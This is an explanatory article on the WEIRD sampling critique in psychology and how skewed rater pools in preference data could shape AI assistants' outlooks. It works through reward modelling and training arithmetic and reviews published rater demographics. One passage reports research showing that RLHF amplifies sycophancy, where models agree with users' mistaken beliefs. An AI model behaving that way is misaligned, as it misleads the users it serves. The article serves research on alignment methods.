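# The WEIRD sampling problem in AI preference data

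## The critique of psychology's samples and the stages of model training

The WEIRD sampling problem in AI preference data is the concern that language models, which are programs that produce text, reflect the outlook of a small and unusual part of humanity. Companies turn a language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude partly by paying people, called raters, to compare its answers and mark the better one. The records of these choices are preference data. If most raters come from a few countries and social groups, the assistant may learn what those groups like and answer everyone accordingly. But a skewed outlook in a model does not by itself show that the raters caused it, because the people who wrote the text the model first learned from may be just as unrepresentative, and so may the staff who write the raters' instructions.

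The acronym WEIRD comes from psychology. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticized behavioural scientists for making claims about all humans after studying people almost exclusively from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

### Narrow samples and unusual people

Henrich and colleagues took their figures from the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's 2008 audit of leading journals in six branches of psychology. Between 2003 and 2007, 68% of the subjects in those journals came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which held about 12% of the world's population. Researchers had mostly studied people who lived nearby, and 73% of first authors worked at American universities. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples and 80% of the samples from elsewhere consisted entirely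 of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

Henrich and colleagues allow that a researcher may generalize from a narrow sample if people vary little in what is being studied, or if the sampled population is near the middle of the human range. The critique therefore contains two claims that later writers often conflate. The narrowness claim is about who took part in the studies, and a count of journal articles is enough to establish it. The outlier claim is that WEIRD people are frequently at one end of the human range, which would make them among the worst people to generalize from. Establishing the outlier claim requires comparable measurements from many societies, and it could be false even though the narrowness claim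 is true.

To support the outlier claim, Henrich and colleagues made four comparisons, each narrower than the last. They first compared industrialized societies with small-scale ones, such as groups of foragers and subsistence farmers. They then compared Western societies with other industrialized societies. In one experiment on cooperation, students in about half of the samples paid to punish partners who had contributed more to a common pot than they had, but students in the United States, Britain and Australia hardly ever did so. The third comparison was between Americans and other Westerners. In a survey of six Western countries, only the Americans preferred a choice of fifty ice-cream flavours to one of ten. Finally, they compared university-educated Americans with other Americans, who feel more pressure to conform and draw more on community and religion in their moral reasoning.

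The most famous finding concerns the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines are the same length but one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has fins that splay outwards. Western viewers usually see the line with the splayed fins as longer. In the 1960s, a team of anthropologists and psychologists showed versions of the figure to adults and children in many societies, varying the lengths until people judged the lines equal. Henrich and colleagues plot the results for 16 societies. American undergraduates needed the shorter-looking line to be about a fifth longer than the other. The San, foragers of the Kalahari, needed no measurable difference, so for them there was no illusion. The American students differed from every other society, while many of the other societies were statistically indistinguishable from one another. The original team suspected that growing up among right-angled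 rooms and buildings affects how people see the lines.

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player a sum of real money, and that player offers a share of it to an anonymous partner. Both keep their shares if the partner accepts, and neither gets anything if the partner refuses. A purely selfish partner would take any amount above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. But subjects in industrialized countries, most of them students, typically offer between 40% and 50%, and partners often refuse offers below about 30%. Some theorists took this as evidence of an evolved human sense of fairness. Researchers then ran the game and others like it in 23 small-scale societies, and in some of the smallest, people made low offers and their partners accepted them. In almost half of the societies, some people also refused offers that were too generous,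 which nobody had seen students do. Offers rose with a society's involvement in markets and with membership of a world religion, so the students may have been following local norms about money and strangers. Henrich and colleagues point out that if the theorists had known only the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, they would not have seen any fairness that needed explaining.

In a comparison of 15 societies, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea made slightly higher offers than Americans did. Narrowing the sample also doesn't always make it more unusual. In a variant of the game where the partner cannot refuse, American adults outside university gave away 47% on average and first-year students gave 32%, which put the students closer to the Tsimane than the other adults were. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted that psychology's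 recruitment was badly unbalanced but suggested that players in different places were interpreting the games differently, without any deep difference in psychology. That is a serious objection to a theory of human nature, but it matters less for language models, because a model can pick up the interpretations of the people it learns from.

Henrich and colleagues also list many similarities across cultures. For example, people in very different societies recognize the same basic facial expressions and come to understand that others can hold false beliefs. Their review set aside several subjects, including personal values and personality traits, which psychologists already expected to differ between societies. The paper was surprising because it found variation in vision and reasoning, where few had looked for it. Much of what raters judge in a chatbot's answer, such as whether advice to a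 quarrelling family is wise or a joke is offensive, belongs with the subjects that psychologists already expected to vary.

### Cultural distance

In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell, Henrich and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of cultural distance between populations. They adapted the fixation index, which geneticists use to express how far two populations differ in their gene variants. They replaced the genetic data with answers to the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values and beliefs with national samples from many countries. They treated each question as a position on the genome and each answer as a variant. Their data covered two waves of the survey between 2005 and 2014, with 170,247 people in 80 countries.

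For a single question the formula is:

D = (T − W) / T

T is the chance that two people picked at random from the combined populations give different answers, and W is the chance that two people picked at random from the same population do. The cultural distance between two countries is the average of D across all questions. This distance is 0 if the two populations split in the same proportions on every question, however much people within each disagree, and 1 if on every question everybody in one population says yes and everybody in the other says no.

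Suppose two thirds of one population and one third of an equally large one answer yes to a question. Together they split evenly, so two people drawn at random from the combined population differ half the time, and T is 1/2. Two people drawn from the same population differ with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, so W is 4/9. D is then 1/9, or about 0.11. In general, when two equally large populations together split evenly on a yes-or-no question, D is the square of the difference between their shares of yes answers, so a small D can reflect a large disagreement.

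Canada's distance from the United States is 0.026, Japan's is 0.115, China's is 0.150 and Egypt's, the largest, is 0.234. On an evenly split question, Canada's figure would correspond to a gap of 16 percentage points and Egypt's to one of 48. These gaps only give a rough sense of scale, because the real distances average over many questions with gaps of all sizes. If anything, the method understates differences. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "strongly agree" with "agree", and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", because people in some countries favour extreme answers whatever the question, but this also hides real differences in strength of feeling.

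The American scale measures how far a country lies from the United States, but not in which direction. Sweden (0.115) and Colombia (0.102) are about equally far from the United States, yet the distance between them is 0.261, which is greater than the distance between the United States and any country in the data. Zambia (0.083) is closer to the United States than Norway (0.124) is. The same limitation applies when researchers use the scale on language models, as in the later finding that models' answers resemble those of a country's people less the further that country lies from the United States.

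The scale also partly tests the outlier claim. Countries further from the United States on the scale tend to score lower on a standard measure of individualism (a correlation of −0.51), and distance from the United States is also associated with many other psychological differences. Distance from China predicts far fewer of these differences and does not predict individualism. One explanation is that Americans really are unusual. Muthukrishna and colleagues offer another, compatible explanation, which is that Western researchers may have chosen to measure traits that seemed odd to them in other countries. Chinese researchers might have chosen traits on which China was the exception.

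### Objections to the critique

The largest body of evidence on the other side comes from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychological experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries. Half of the effects replicated under the project's strict test. Eleven of the 28 varied between samples by more than chance would explain, and most of these were among the largest effects, but only one showed even moderate variation. *Many Labs 2* found little difference between samples from WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures. On the face of it, the results depended much more on the effect being studied than on the people in the sample.

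Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, disputed what anyone could conclude from this. The team included all three researchers who wrote the 2010 critique. They noted that Americans made up 39% of the participants, and that the project recruited everywhere through universities or Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, so even the samples from poorer countries leaned towards the educated and well-off. The project separated WEIRD from less WEIRD countries at the average score, which grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay. Nobody had chosen the experiments based on predictions about where their results should vary, and an effect that doesn't appear anywhere cannot differ from place to place. Simulations showed that a project with this design had little power to detect cultural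 differences even if they existed.

That is a good case against treating *Many Labs 2* as proof that cultures are alike, but it is not evidence that they differ. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the data with better measures of culture, the effects of culture grew slightly and the project's conclusions largely held. The dispute has limited bearing on language models in any case. The replications tested whether a change in the experiment, such as a different wording of a problem, shifted people's answers by a similar amount everywhere. Two populations can shift by the same amount from very different starting points, and preference data record those starting points.

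Others object that sorting the world into WEIRD and everyone else hides most of the variation, including variation within the West. Replication Index, a blog on research methods, notes that France, Germany and Sweden all count as WEIRD, although the typical research subject was a white, middle-class American student. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared regions inside large populations and found an average cultural distance of 0.11 between regions of India, 0.09 within the European Union, 0.05 within China and 0.01 within the United States. A single figure for India therefore covers regions about as far apart culturally as the United States and Japan.

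The defenders largely concede this. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the acronym as a consciousness-raising device and say that nobody should score countries on each of its five letters. Henrich and colleagues had warned in the original paper that their comparisons did not form a single scale. It is safest to treat WEIRD as a matter of degree and to apply it to populations. Because countries vary internally, a company could recruit raters in thirty of them and still gather people who resemble one another, and Americans, more than they resemble their compatriots. People paid to rate chatbot answers usually have schooling, an internet connection and some command of the language of the task, while more than 700 million adults worldwide have never been to school.

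Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, defends convenience samples, which consist of whoever is easiest to recruit, as essential to basic psychology. Researchers testing whether a mechanism exists at all can reasonably begin with students at their own university. This defence applies poorly to raters, because a company uses their judgements to decide how a product will behave towards its users, not to test a theory. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether the raters' tastes match those of the people they represent.

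### Sampling since 2010

Psychologists have often cited the critique but have changed their recruitment little. *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, by Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, repeated Arnett's audit on the same six journals for 2014 to 2018. The American share had fallen to a little over 60%, mainly because more samples came from Western Europe and other English-speaking countries. Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where most people live, supplied between 4% and 5%. The newest audit, by Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026), found an American share of 59% across 1,217 studies published in six leading journals in 2024. These may not be the same journals Arnett audited, so the last small drop may partly reflect the choice of journals.

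Other counts are similar. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* reports that 9% of the samples in *Psychological Science*, a leading general journal, came from outside the West in the first three months of 2023, compared with 10% in both 2014 and 2017. Petrutiu and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined five British journals from 2021 to 2023 and found that Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together accounted for 8.7% of samples. Reusing older data also preserves the imbalance. Górski (2026), in *The Weird Essence*, traced 92% of the samples in 322 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, to WEIRD countries.

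Psychologists now write better about their samples. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, an audit of 728 articles in *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024, found better justification of sample sizes and more restrained conclusions, but limited progress on where participants came from. This restraint has not changed how psychologists see their subject. Undark's *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?* reports that when the developmental psychologist Cristine Legare asks audiences of researchers how many consider themselves "Western ethnopsychologists", they are baffled.

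### How developers make a language model

To make the same criticism of language models, a critic must show that the raters are a narrow sample, that their judgements differ from those of the people they stand for, and that training carries this difference into the model's answers. The raters also become involved late in training, after several other groups have had a chance to influence the model.

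The process starts with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from web pages, books and computer code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Trillions of such predictions produce a base model.

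A base model does little more than continue text. Given the opening of a sermon, for example, it produces more of the sermon. It reflects many outlooks, but unequally, because some people and some languages account for far more of the internet's text than others. Developers also affect the mix by choosing which sources to collect and removing pages they consider toxic or badly written, often with a filter trained on examples of good and bad pages. People choose those examples, and a filter that uses encyclopedias and newspapers as its standard will reject some communities' ordinary writing as low quality.

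Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Writers compose good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict these answers in the same way that it learned to predict web pages. This trains the base model to respond like an assistant. The writers' outlook can enter through the advice they think sensible, the requests they decline and the examples they choose, such as a wedding with a white dress or a household of two parents and their children. The company's instructions to the writers also shape the answers. Many developers now take some or all of the sample answers from an existing model, which passes on whatever outlook that model has to the new one.

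Raters' judgments enter training during preference optimization. A rater reads a request and two or more answers, then marks the best one, usually with the company's guidelines at hand. Raters cannot read everything the model writes, so developers commonly use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer to a request a single score. Training raises the scores of answers the raters chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read. Developers use these scores to adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimization, another common method, adjusts the assistant directly from the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

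A skewed rater pool would affect the model at this stage, but raters choose within limits set by others. The company decides which requests they see, and it may instruct them to reward politeness or caution regardless of their own preferences. The answers come from a model that has already been pretrained and fine-tuned. If a rater in Lagos gets two answers that both sound like an American therapist, the rater can pick the better one, but that choice will count in favour of answers in that voice. So recruiting raters from all over the world would not guarantee a model with a broad outlook, and a model's narrow outlook could have causes other than a narrow rater pool.

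Part of post-training requires no opinions. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, and the assistant learns from the result. Where answers can't be checked this way, many developers now replace some of the raters with AI feedback, in which another model compares the answers, often using a list of written principles. The feedback reflects the outlook of whoever wrote the principles. It also reflects the judging model's preferences, which come from its pretraining text and, if people rated its answers at an earlier stage, from those raters. An assistant can therefore pick up the preferences of raters who never saw its answers, so a company does not remove raters' influence simply by no longer hiring them.

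## In theory: how a skewed rater pool would change a model

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has a good job offer abroad and a sick mother at home, and asks what to do. The model writes two answers for raters to compare. Answer 1 advises her to take the job and arrange care from a distance, and answer 2 advises her to stay. People from WEIRD populations (group A) choose answer 1 with probability 0.7, and people from the rest of the world (group B) choose it with probability 0.2. Group A makes up 15% of the target population, the people whose judgements the raters should represent, but 80% of the rater pool. These numbers are illustrative and make it possible to trace the effect of a skewed pool through each stage of training to the model's answers.

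### From the rater pool to the reward

A rater picked at random from the pool chooses answer 1 with probability 0.80 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.60. For a person picked at random from the target population, the probability is 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.275. So most of the pool would prefer that the woman go abroad, while nearly three quarters of the target population would prefer that she stay.

For any number of groups, let s be a group's share of the pool, t its share of the target population and p the probability that its members choose answer 1. The pool's preference then differs from the target population's by

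error = sum over all groups of (s − t) × p

With two groups, any share that group A gains in the pool is a share that group B loses, and the sum shortens to

error = (sA − tA) × (pA − pB)

In the example this is 0.65 × 0.5, or 0.325, the gap between 0.60 and 0.275. Because the two factors multiply, a skewed pool has no effect on questions where the groups agree. The first factor measures how narrow the sample is, and the second measures how unusual its members are. These correspond to the two claims in Henrich and colleagues' critique of psychology. Cultural distances give a rough idea of how large the second factor might be. On an evenly split question, the 16-point gap between Canada and the United States would put this pool's preference off by 10 points, and the 48-point gap between Egypt and the United States would put it off by 31.

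The formula assumes that the raters from each group choose as the rest of their group would, but recruitment can easily make this false. Suppose the company corrects the proportions to 15% and 85% but finds its group B raters through an English-language job site, and these raters choose answer 1 half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The pool's preference for answer 1 is now 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.5, or 0.53, so a majority still favours it. A count of raters by country would not reveal the problem. Weighting underrepresented raters more heavily, as survey researchers often do, would not solve it either, because the weights only multiply the answers of the people who signed up.

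The reward model has to turn the raters' choices into scores. Most developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace its mathematics to earlier work by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament. If the two answers have rewards r1 and r2, the model's probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

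P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means that 73% prefer answer 1, and a difference of 2 means that 88% do. Solving for the difference gives

r1 − r2 = ln(P / (1 − P))

The skewed pool's 0.60 becomes a difference of +0.41, and the target population's 0.275 becomes −0.97. The skew changes the sign, so training will push the model towards the answer that most of the target population rejects.

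The Bradley-Terry model treats all raters as interchangeable. It assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality that everybody perceives with some noise, so a 60% preference implies that answer 1 is slightly better. In the example, two groups with opposed views produced that 60%. Halpern and colleagues point out that a population indifferent between two answers can produce the same comparisons as one split into two equal camps with strong, opposing preferences. If each rater supplies only one comparison, nobody can tell these cases apart from the data. A developer who sees a reward difference of +0.41 therefore can't tell whether it comes from a mild preference that everyone shares or from the mix of raters the company recruited.

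Many developers simplify the data further by collecting several judgements on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. With enough raters per pair, a 60% preference becomes unanimous in the reward model's training data.

### From the reward to the model's answers

The developer then uses these rewards to adjust the starting model, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. Formally, training maximizes

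average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one takes each answer the new model might give, divides its new probability by its old one, takes the logarithm, and averages over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The penalty weight β sets the cost of moving away. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so in their notation a large β means a weak penalty.)

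With two answers, the solution takes only a few lines. Let q be the probability that the starting model gives answer 1 and x the probability that the new model does. Training maximizes

x·r1 + (1 − x)·r2 − β[x ln(x/q) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − q))]

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (r1 − r2)/β

Under the Bradley-Terry model, r1 − r2 is the logarithm of the raters' odds in favour of answer 1, so

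new odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and show that it also holds for direct preference optimization.

Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 1. Training then makes the model reproduce its raters' split exactly, so a model trained on the skewed pool recommends the job in 60% of conversations, and one trained on a pool that matches the target population does so in 27.5%. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, and the 32.5-point error in the preference data almost completely reverses the model's advice. The skewed pool's odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1, so the model recommends the job 98% of the time.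 With the matching pool, it does so about once in 16,000 conversations.

A weak penalty magnifies some skews but shrinks others. If 90% of the pool and 60% of the target population preferred answer 1, a model trained with β at 0.1 would give that answer more than 98% of the time with either set of raters, and the 30-point error would almost disappear. The skew does most damage when it changes which answer has the majority. In the original example, the majority changes when group A passes 60% of the pool. The model recommends the job 73% of the time with group A at 65%, and 27% of the time with group A at 55%. A company that cut group A from 80% to 65% of its pool would remove almost a quarter of the excess, but its model would still usually give the minority's advice.

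The same arithmetic means that a model trained on a representative pool is not itself representative. More than a quarter of the target population prefers answer 1, yet the model trained on the matching pool almost never gives it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme version "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. With no penalty, the model always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%.

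Some amplification is desirable. If raters disagree because some misread the question, a model that follows the majority filters out their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset and that much of this was probably noise. But the formula treats a careless rater the same as a rater with a different view of family duty. It also describes a model trained to its optimum, which real training runs only approach, although experiments have found that trained models amplify majority opinions too.

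### How pretraining enters

So far the starting model has been neutral. Now suppose its pretraining text, much of it written by people from WEIRD populations, leads it to recommend the job 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. The formula multiplies these odds by the raters' contribution.

| Starting model recommends the job | Penalty weight β | After training on the skewed pool | After training on a pool that matches the target |
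|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% | 0.006% |
| 90% | 1 | 93% | 77% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.06% |

With β at 1, a model trained on a perfectly representative pool still recommends the job 77% of the time, although only 27.5% of the population favour it. An auditor who saw only the finished model might blame the raters, even though their ratings had made it recommend the job less often. With β at 0.1, the raters' preferences override the starting model almost completely. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether raters or pretraining matter more for a model's outlook, because that depends on how hard the developer trains and how strongly the starting model leans.

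Real starting models often favor one answer over another by much more than 9 to 1. Xiao and colleagues had a model write two answers to each request and found that it usually gave one a far higher probability than the other, possibly because the probability of a text falls rapidly with its length. But these odds compare two exact wordings. Many wordings can recommend the same course of action, so the odds between two outlooks are probably less lopsided.

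Raters' preferences also change a model less when it already leans strongly towards one answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a different rater bias, the tendency to prefer answers that agree with the user's mistaken beliefs. It shows that this bias passes into the reward and that optimization then amplifies it, though optimization cannot create a bias that is absent from the reward. It also shows that the change in behaviour scales with q(1 − q), where q is the starting model's probability of showing the behaviour. Under a strong penalty, the same reward difference moves a model that recommends the job half the time about 25 times as far as one that recommends it 99% of the time.

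When there are more than two possible answers, pretraining also affects their ranking. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer separately, the Bradley-Terry model ranks each answer by its chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. The alternatives come from the language model, so the ranking depends on what that model tends to write.

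Suppose a third answer advises the woman to take her mother with her. 60% of raters prefer taking the job alone to staying, 55% prefer taking the job alone to taking the mother along, and 90% prefer staying to taking the mother along. If the model writes the three answers equally often, raters prefer staying to a randomly drawn answer 60% of the time and taking the job alone 55% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Staying therefore gets the highest reward, even though most raters would rather she took the job. If the raters' preferences stay the same but the model suggests taking the mother along only once in ten answers and divides the rest evenly, staying falls to 49.5% and taking the job alone gets the highest reward.

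The reward model is usually a converted language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, trained reward models from two different language models on identical preference data and found that they still favoured different values. A reward model also has to score every request and answer with one set of internal numbers. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under this restriction, it can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater. The worked example is therefore a best case, in which the raters' preferences reach the model undistorted.

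### Raters and research subjects

The same formula gives the error in an estimate of a population's average whether the skewed sample is students in a psychology study or raters of AI responses. But the two groups do different jobs, so the formula's inputs behave differently.

A company's guidelines can change pA and pB, whereas a psychologist studying how people divide money avoids telling them what a good division would be. If the guidelines tell raters to mark down any answer that makes a family decision for the user, both groups may choose an answer that only sets out the considerations. That would narrow the gap between the groups and reduce the effect of the skew, but the model would then reflect the outlook of the person who wrote the guidelines.

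Companies differ in how much they let raters use their own judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and when choosing raters they favoured people who agreed with them. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. A skew in the raters' backgrounds should matter more when raters rely on their own interpretations. Coyne adds that many guidelines don't say whether raters should apply company policy, their own judgement or their community's standards, so a single dataset may mix all three.

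Raters can also choose only between the answers they are shown, whereas a player in the ultimatum game can offer any share of the money. A rater who thinks the woman's brothers should decide the matter together cannot propose this if neither answer mentions it.

Finally, a company may choose raters for skill. Pharmacists would be a poor sample for a psychologist studying people in general, but a company that wants to know whether a stated dose is safe should prefer them to a cross-section of the public, since the less representative group gives better data on that question. However, pharmacists also have long schooling and middle-class incomes, and if the same raters judge advice about sick mothers, the model will learn their views on family as well as their knowledge of drugs.

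### Choosing a target population

Henrich and colleagues could call psychology's samples unrepresentative because psychologists had made claims about humans in general, which made all humans the target population. A developer makes a product instead, and the product does not determine t in the formula. If the chatbot in the example served a market in which group A made up 80% of the public, the error would be zero, and the company could truthfully call the same raters, giving the same answers, representative.

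Medical researchers have had a similar argument about their samples. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, conclude that representativeness is "a relational property", which depends on the sample, the target population and the question under study. The sample in a drug study needs to match the target population only on factors that could alter the drug's effect. By the same reasoning, a rater pool could represent a country well on questions about spreadsheet formulas but badly on questions about marriage.

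The word "representative" has caused trouble for more than a century. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe how, in 1895, the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying part of a population instead of the whole, and some of his colleagues called the idea dangerous. Kiaer wanted the sample to be an approximate miniature of the population, but no sample can match a population on every characteristic and every combination of characteristics at once. Chasalow and Levy find that people now use "representative" to mean typical, proportionate, accurate, wide in coverage or inclusive, among other things. These meanings can conflict. A pool of 100 raters that matched the world's population would usually contain nobody from most countries, so a company that wanted to hear from small nations would have to give them more than their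 proportional share.

Survey statisticians avoid some of this confusion by describing the population first. *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)* recounts that the statistician Kish required researchers to define a population by its content, units, extent and time. For a chatbot, the content could be its users, or everyone its answers affect, including the woman's mother. If the units are conversations instead of people, heavy users count for more. The extent could be one country or the world. As for time, a company that targets its present users may entrench an existing skew, because people the model serves badly are less likely to be among them.

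*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) explicitly distinguishes its target population, adults in the United States, from the pool of available raters. It uses a lottery to draw a panel that matches the target population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. Country of residence was not one of the seven, so the panel also included people recruited outside the United States. A developer who wanted American opinion on family duty might object to this, while one who cared only about balance between age groups might not. Developers can use census figures to check how closely a panel matches the target on each characteristic, but not to decide which characteristics or target they should choose.

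### When a WEIRD skew is an error and when it is a choice

Whether a WEIRD pool is a mistake depends on what the developer wants from the raters, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority over the model's behaviour because they represent the public, much as a jury or a small legislature does.

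A skewed rater pool is most clearly a mistake when raters serve as evidence of what a community thinks. A company that asks mostly Americans whether people worldwide find a joke offensive has a biased sample, just as a pollster would. The skew is at least as serious a problem if the company claims that its raters give the model legitimacy. Nobody elected the raters, so their authority rests mostly on their resemblance to the public, and a pool that draws 80% of its members from 15% of the population has little claim to that authority. Even on questions of fact, a narrow pool can miss things. Coyne points out that outsiders often fail to anticipate how an answer will hurt people in a situation they have never been in. This supports using a varied pool, though not necessarily a proportionate one.

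If raters merely extend the designers' judgement, Coyne considers complaints about representation "simply misplaced". Designers would naturally pick raters who think as they do. Coyne gives two reasons why a company might be entitled to work this way. The chatbot is its product, so it has a legitimate interest in how the chatbot speaks, at least on matters of style. And if designers make the decisions, the public knows whom to hold responsible for harm, whereas a company that defers to its raters can shift some of the blame to them. A company might also choose on principle to follow human-rights norms rather than the world's majority view on a question such as the legal equality of women. A pool that leaned towards supporters of those norms would then serve its purpose better than a proportionate one.

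These are good reasons, but they have limits. The argument from ownership is convincing for a cheerful or formal tone but much weaker for political controversies. Coyne thinks developers should seek binding public input on those, since leaving everything to the designers risks elitism and paternalism. The defence also applies only to a skew that somebody chose. A company that recruited in English because it was quick and cheap has made no decision about family duty, and if it later describes its model as aligned with human preferences, it is claiming to represent a population it never sampled.

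A deliberate skew is also hard to confine to the subject the company chose it for. The reward model usually gives each answer a single score, so raters hired for their command of English style also influence the answer the woman gets about her mother. Coyne recommends collecting judgements on each quality separately, with different raters and instructions. The company would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict, and whose judgement to use for that.

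## Records of who wrote the text and who rated the answers

Outsiders need to know who the raters were to work out how far a rater pool differs from its target population, but developers have never published this for most models. The fullest records date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic released survey results from some of the people who had trained their first assistants.

### Rater pools in the early training papers

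*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. The contractors wrote sample answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about 5% each were Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean.

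Those percentages fit 18 answers to the question, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. The nationalities of the remaining 22 or so contractors are unknown, so Americans may have made up as few as 3 of the 40 or as many as 25. The percentages are also shares of people rather than of judgements. A few contractors may have done most of the ranking, and OpenAI published no breakdown by rater.

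In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported that at one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Most of their raters were Americans working through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers had tried workers from other countries and thought their data considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. They then built a "select" group, mainly by picking people who held sophisticated and varied conversations with the model. The pool was narrow because the researchers wanted good conversations in English, not because they set out to collect American values.

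Anthropic surveyed 115 of its general workers and 28 of its select workers. Of the general workers, 82% were White and one person identified as Hispanic, though nearly a fifth of Americans do. None of the select workers was over 54. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an overlapping effort in which 324 American workers tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers. Of that group, 79% were White, close to the national figure of 76%, but 66% were college graduates, twice the national figure of 33%.

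| Rater pool | Where the raters came from | People described | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | At least ten countries | 19 of about 40 | 89% |
| Bai and colleagues, general workers | United States | 115 | 64% |
| Bai and colleagues, select workers | About half from the United States, the rest from Upwork with no country given | 28 | 71% |
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | United States | 324 | 66% |

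Other early projects gave less detail. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that OpenAI's raters for a project on summaries were a varied group but "more likely to be White and American". Google used an American pool of raters to label unsafe answers for its chatbot LaMDA, and *LaMDA* (Thoppilan and colleagues, 2022) acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

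Anthropic released its comparisons for anyone to use, so other developers could train on the preferences of the same small group of Americans without recruiting their own raters.

### Disclosure since 2022

Companies have since become more secretive. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index changed many of its indicators and added several companies that year, which may account for part of the fall.

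Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, graded Anthropic's transparency about Claude 4 in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic said it got human-generated data from its own teams and outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary. Anthropic scored zero on naming its main sources, on publishing the instructions it gave workers, and on an indicator that covers workers' pay, location and protections.

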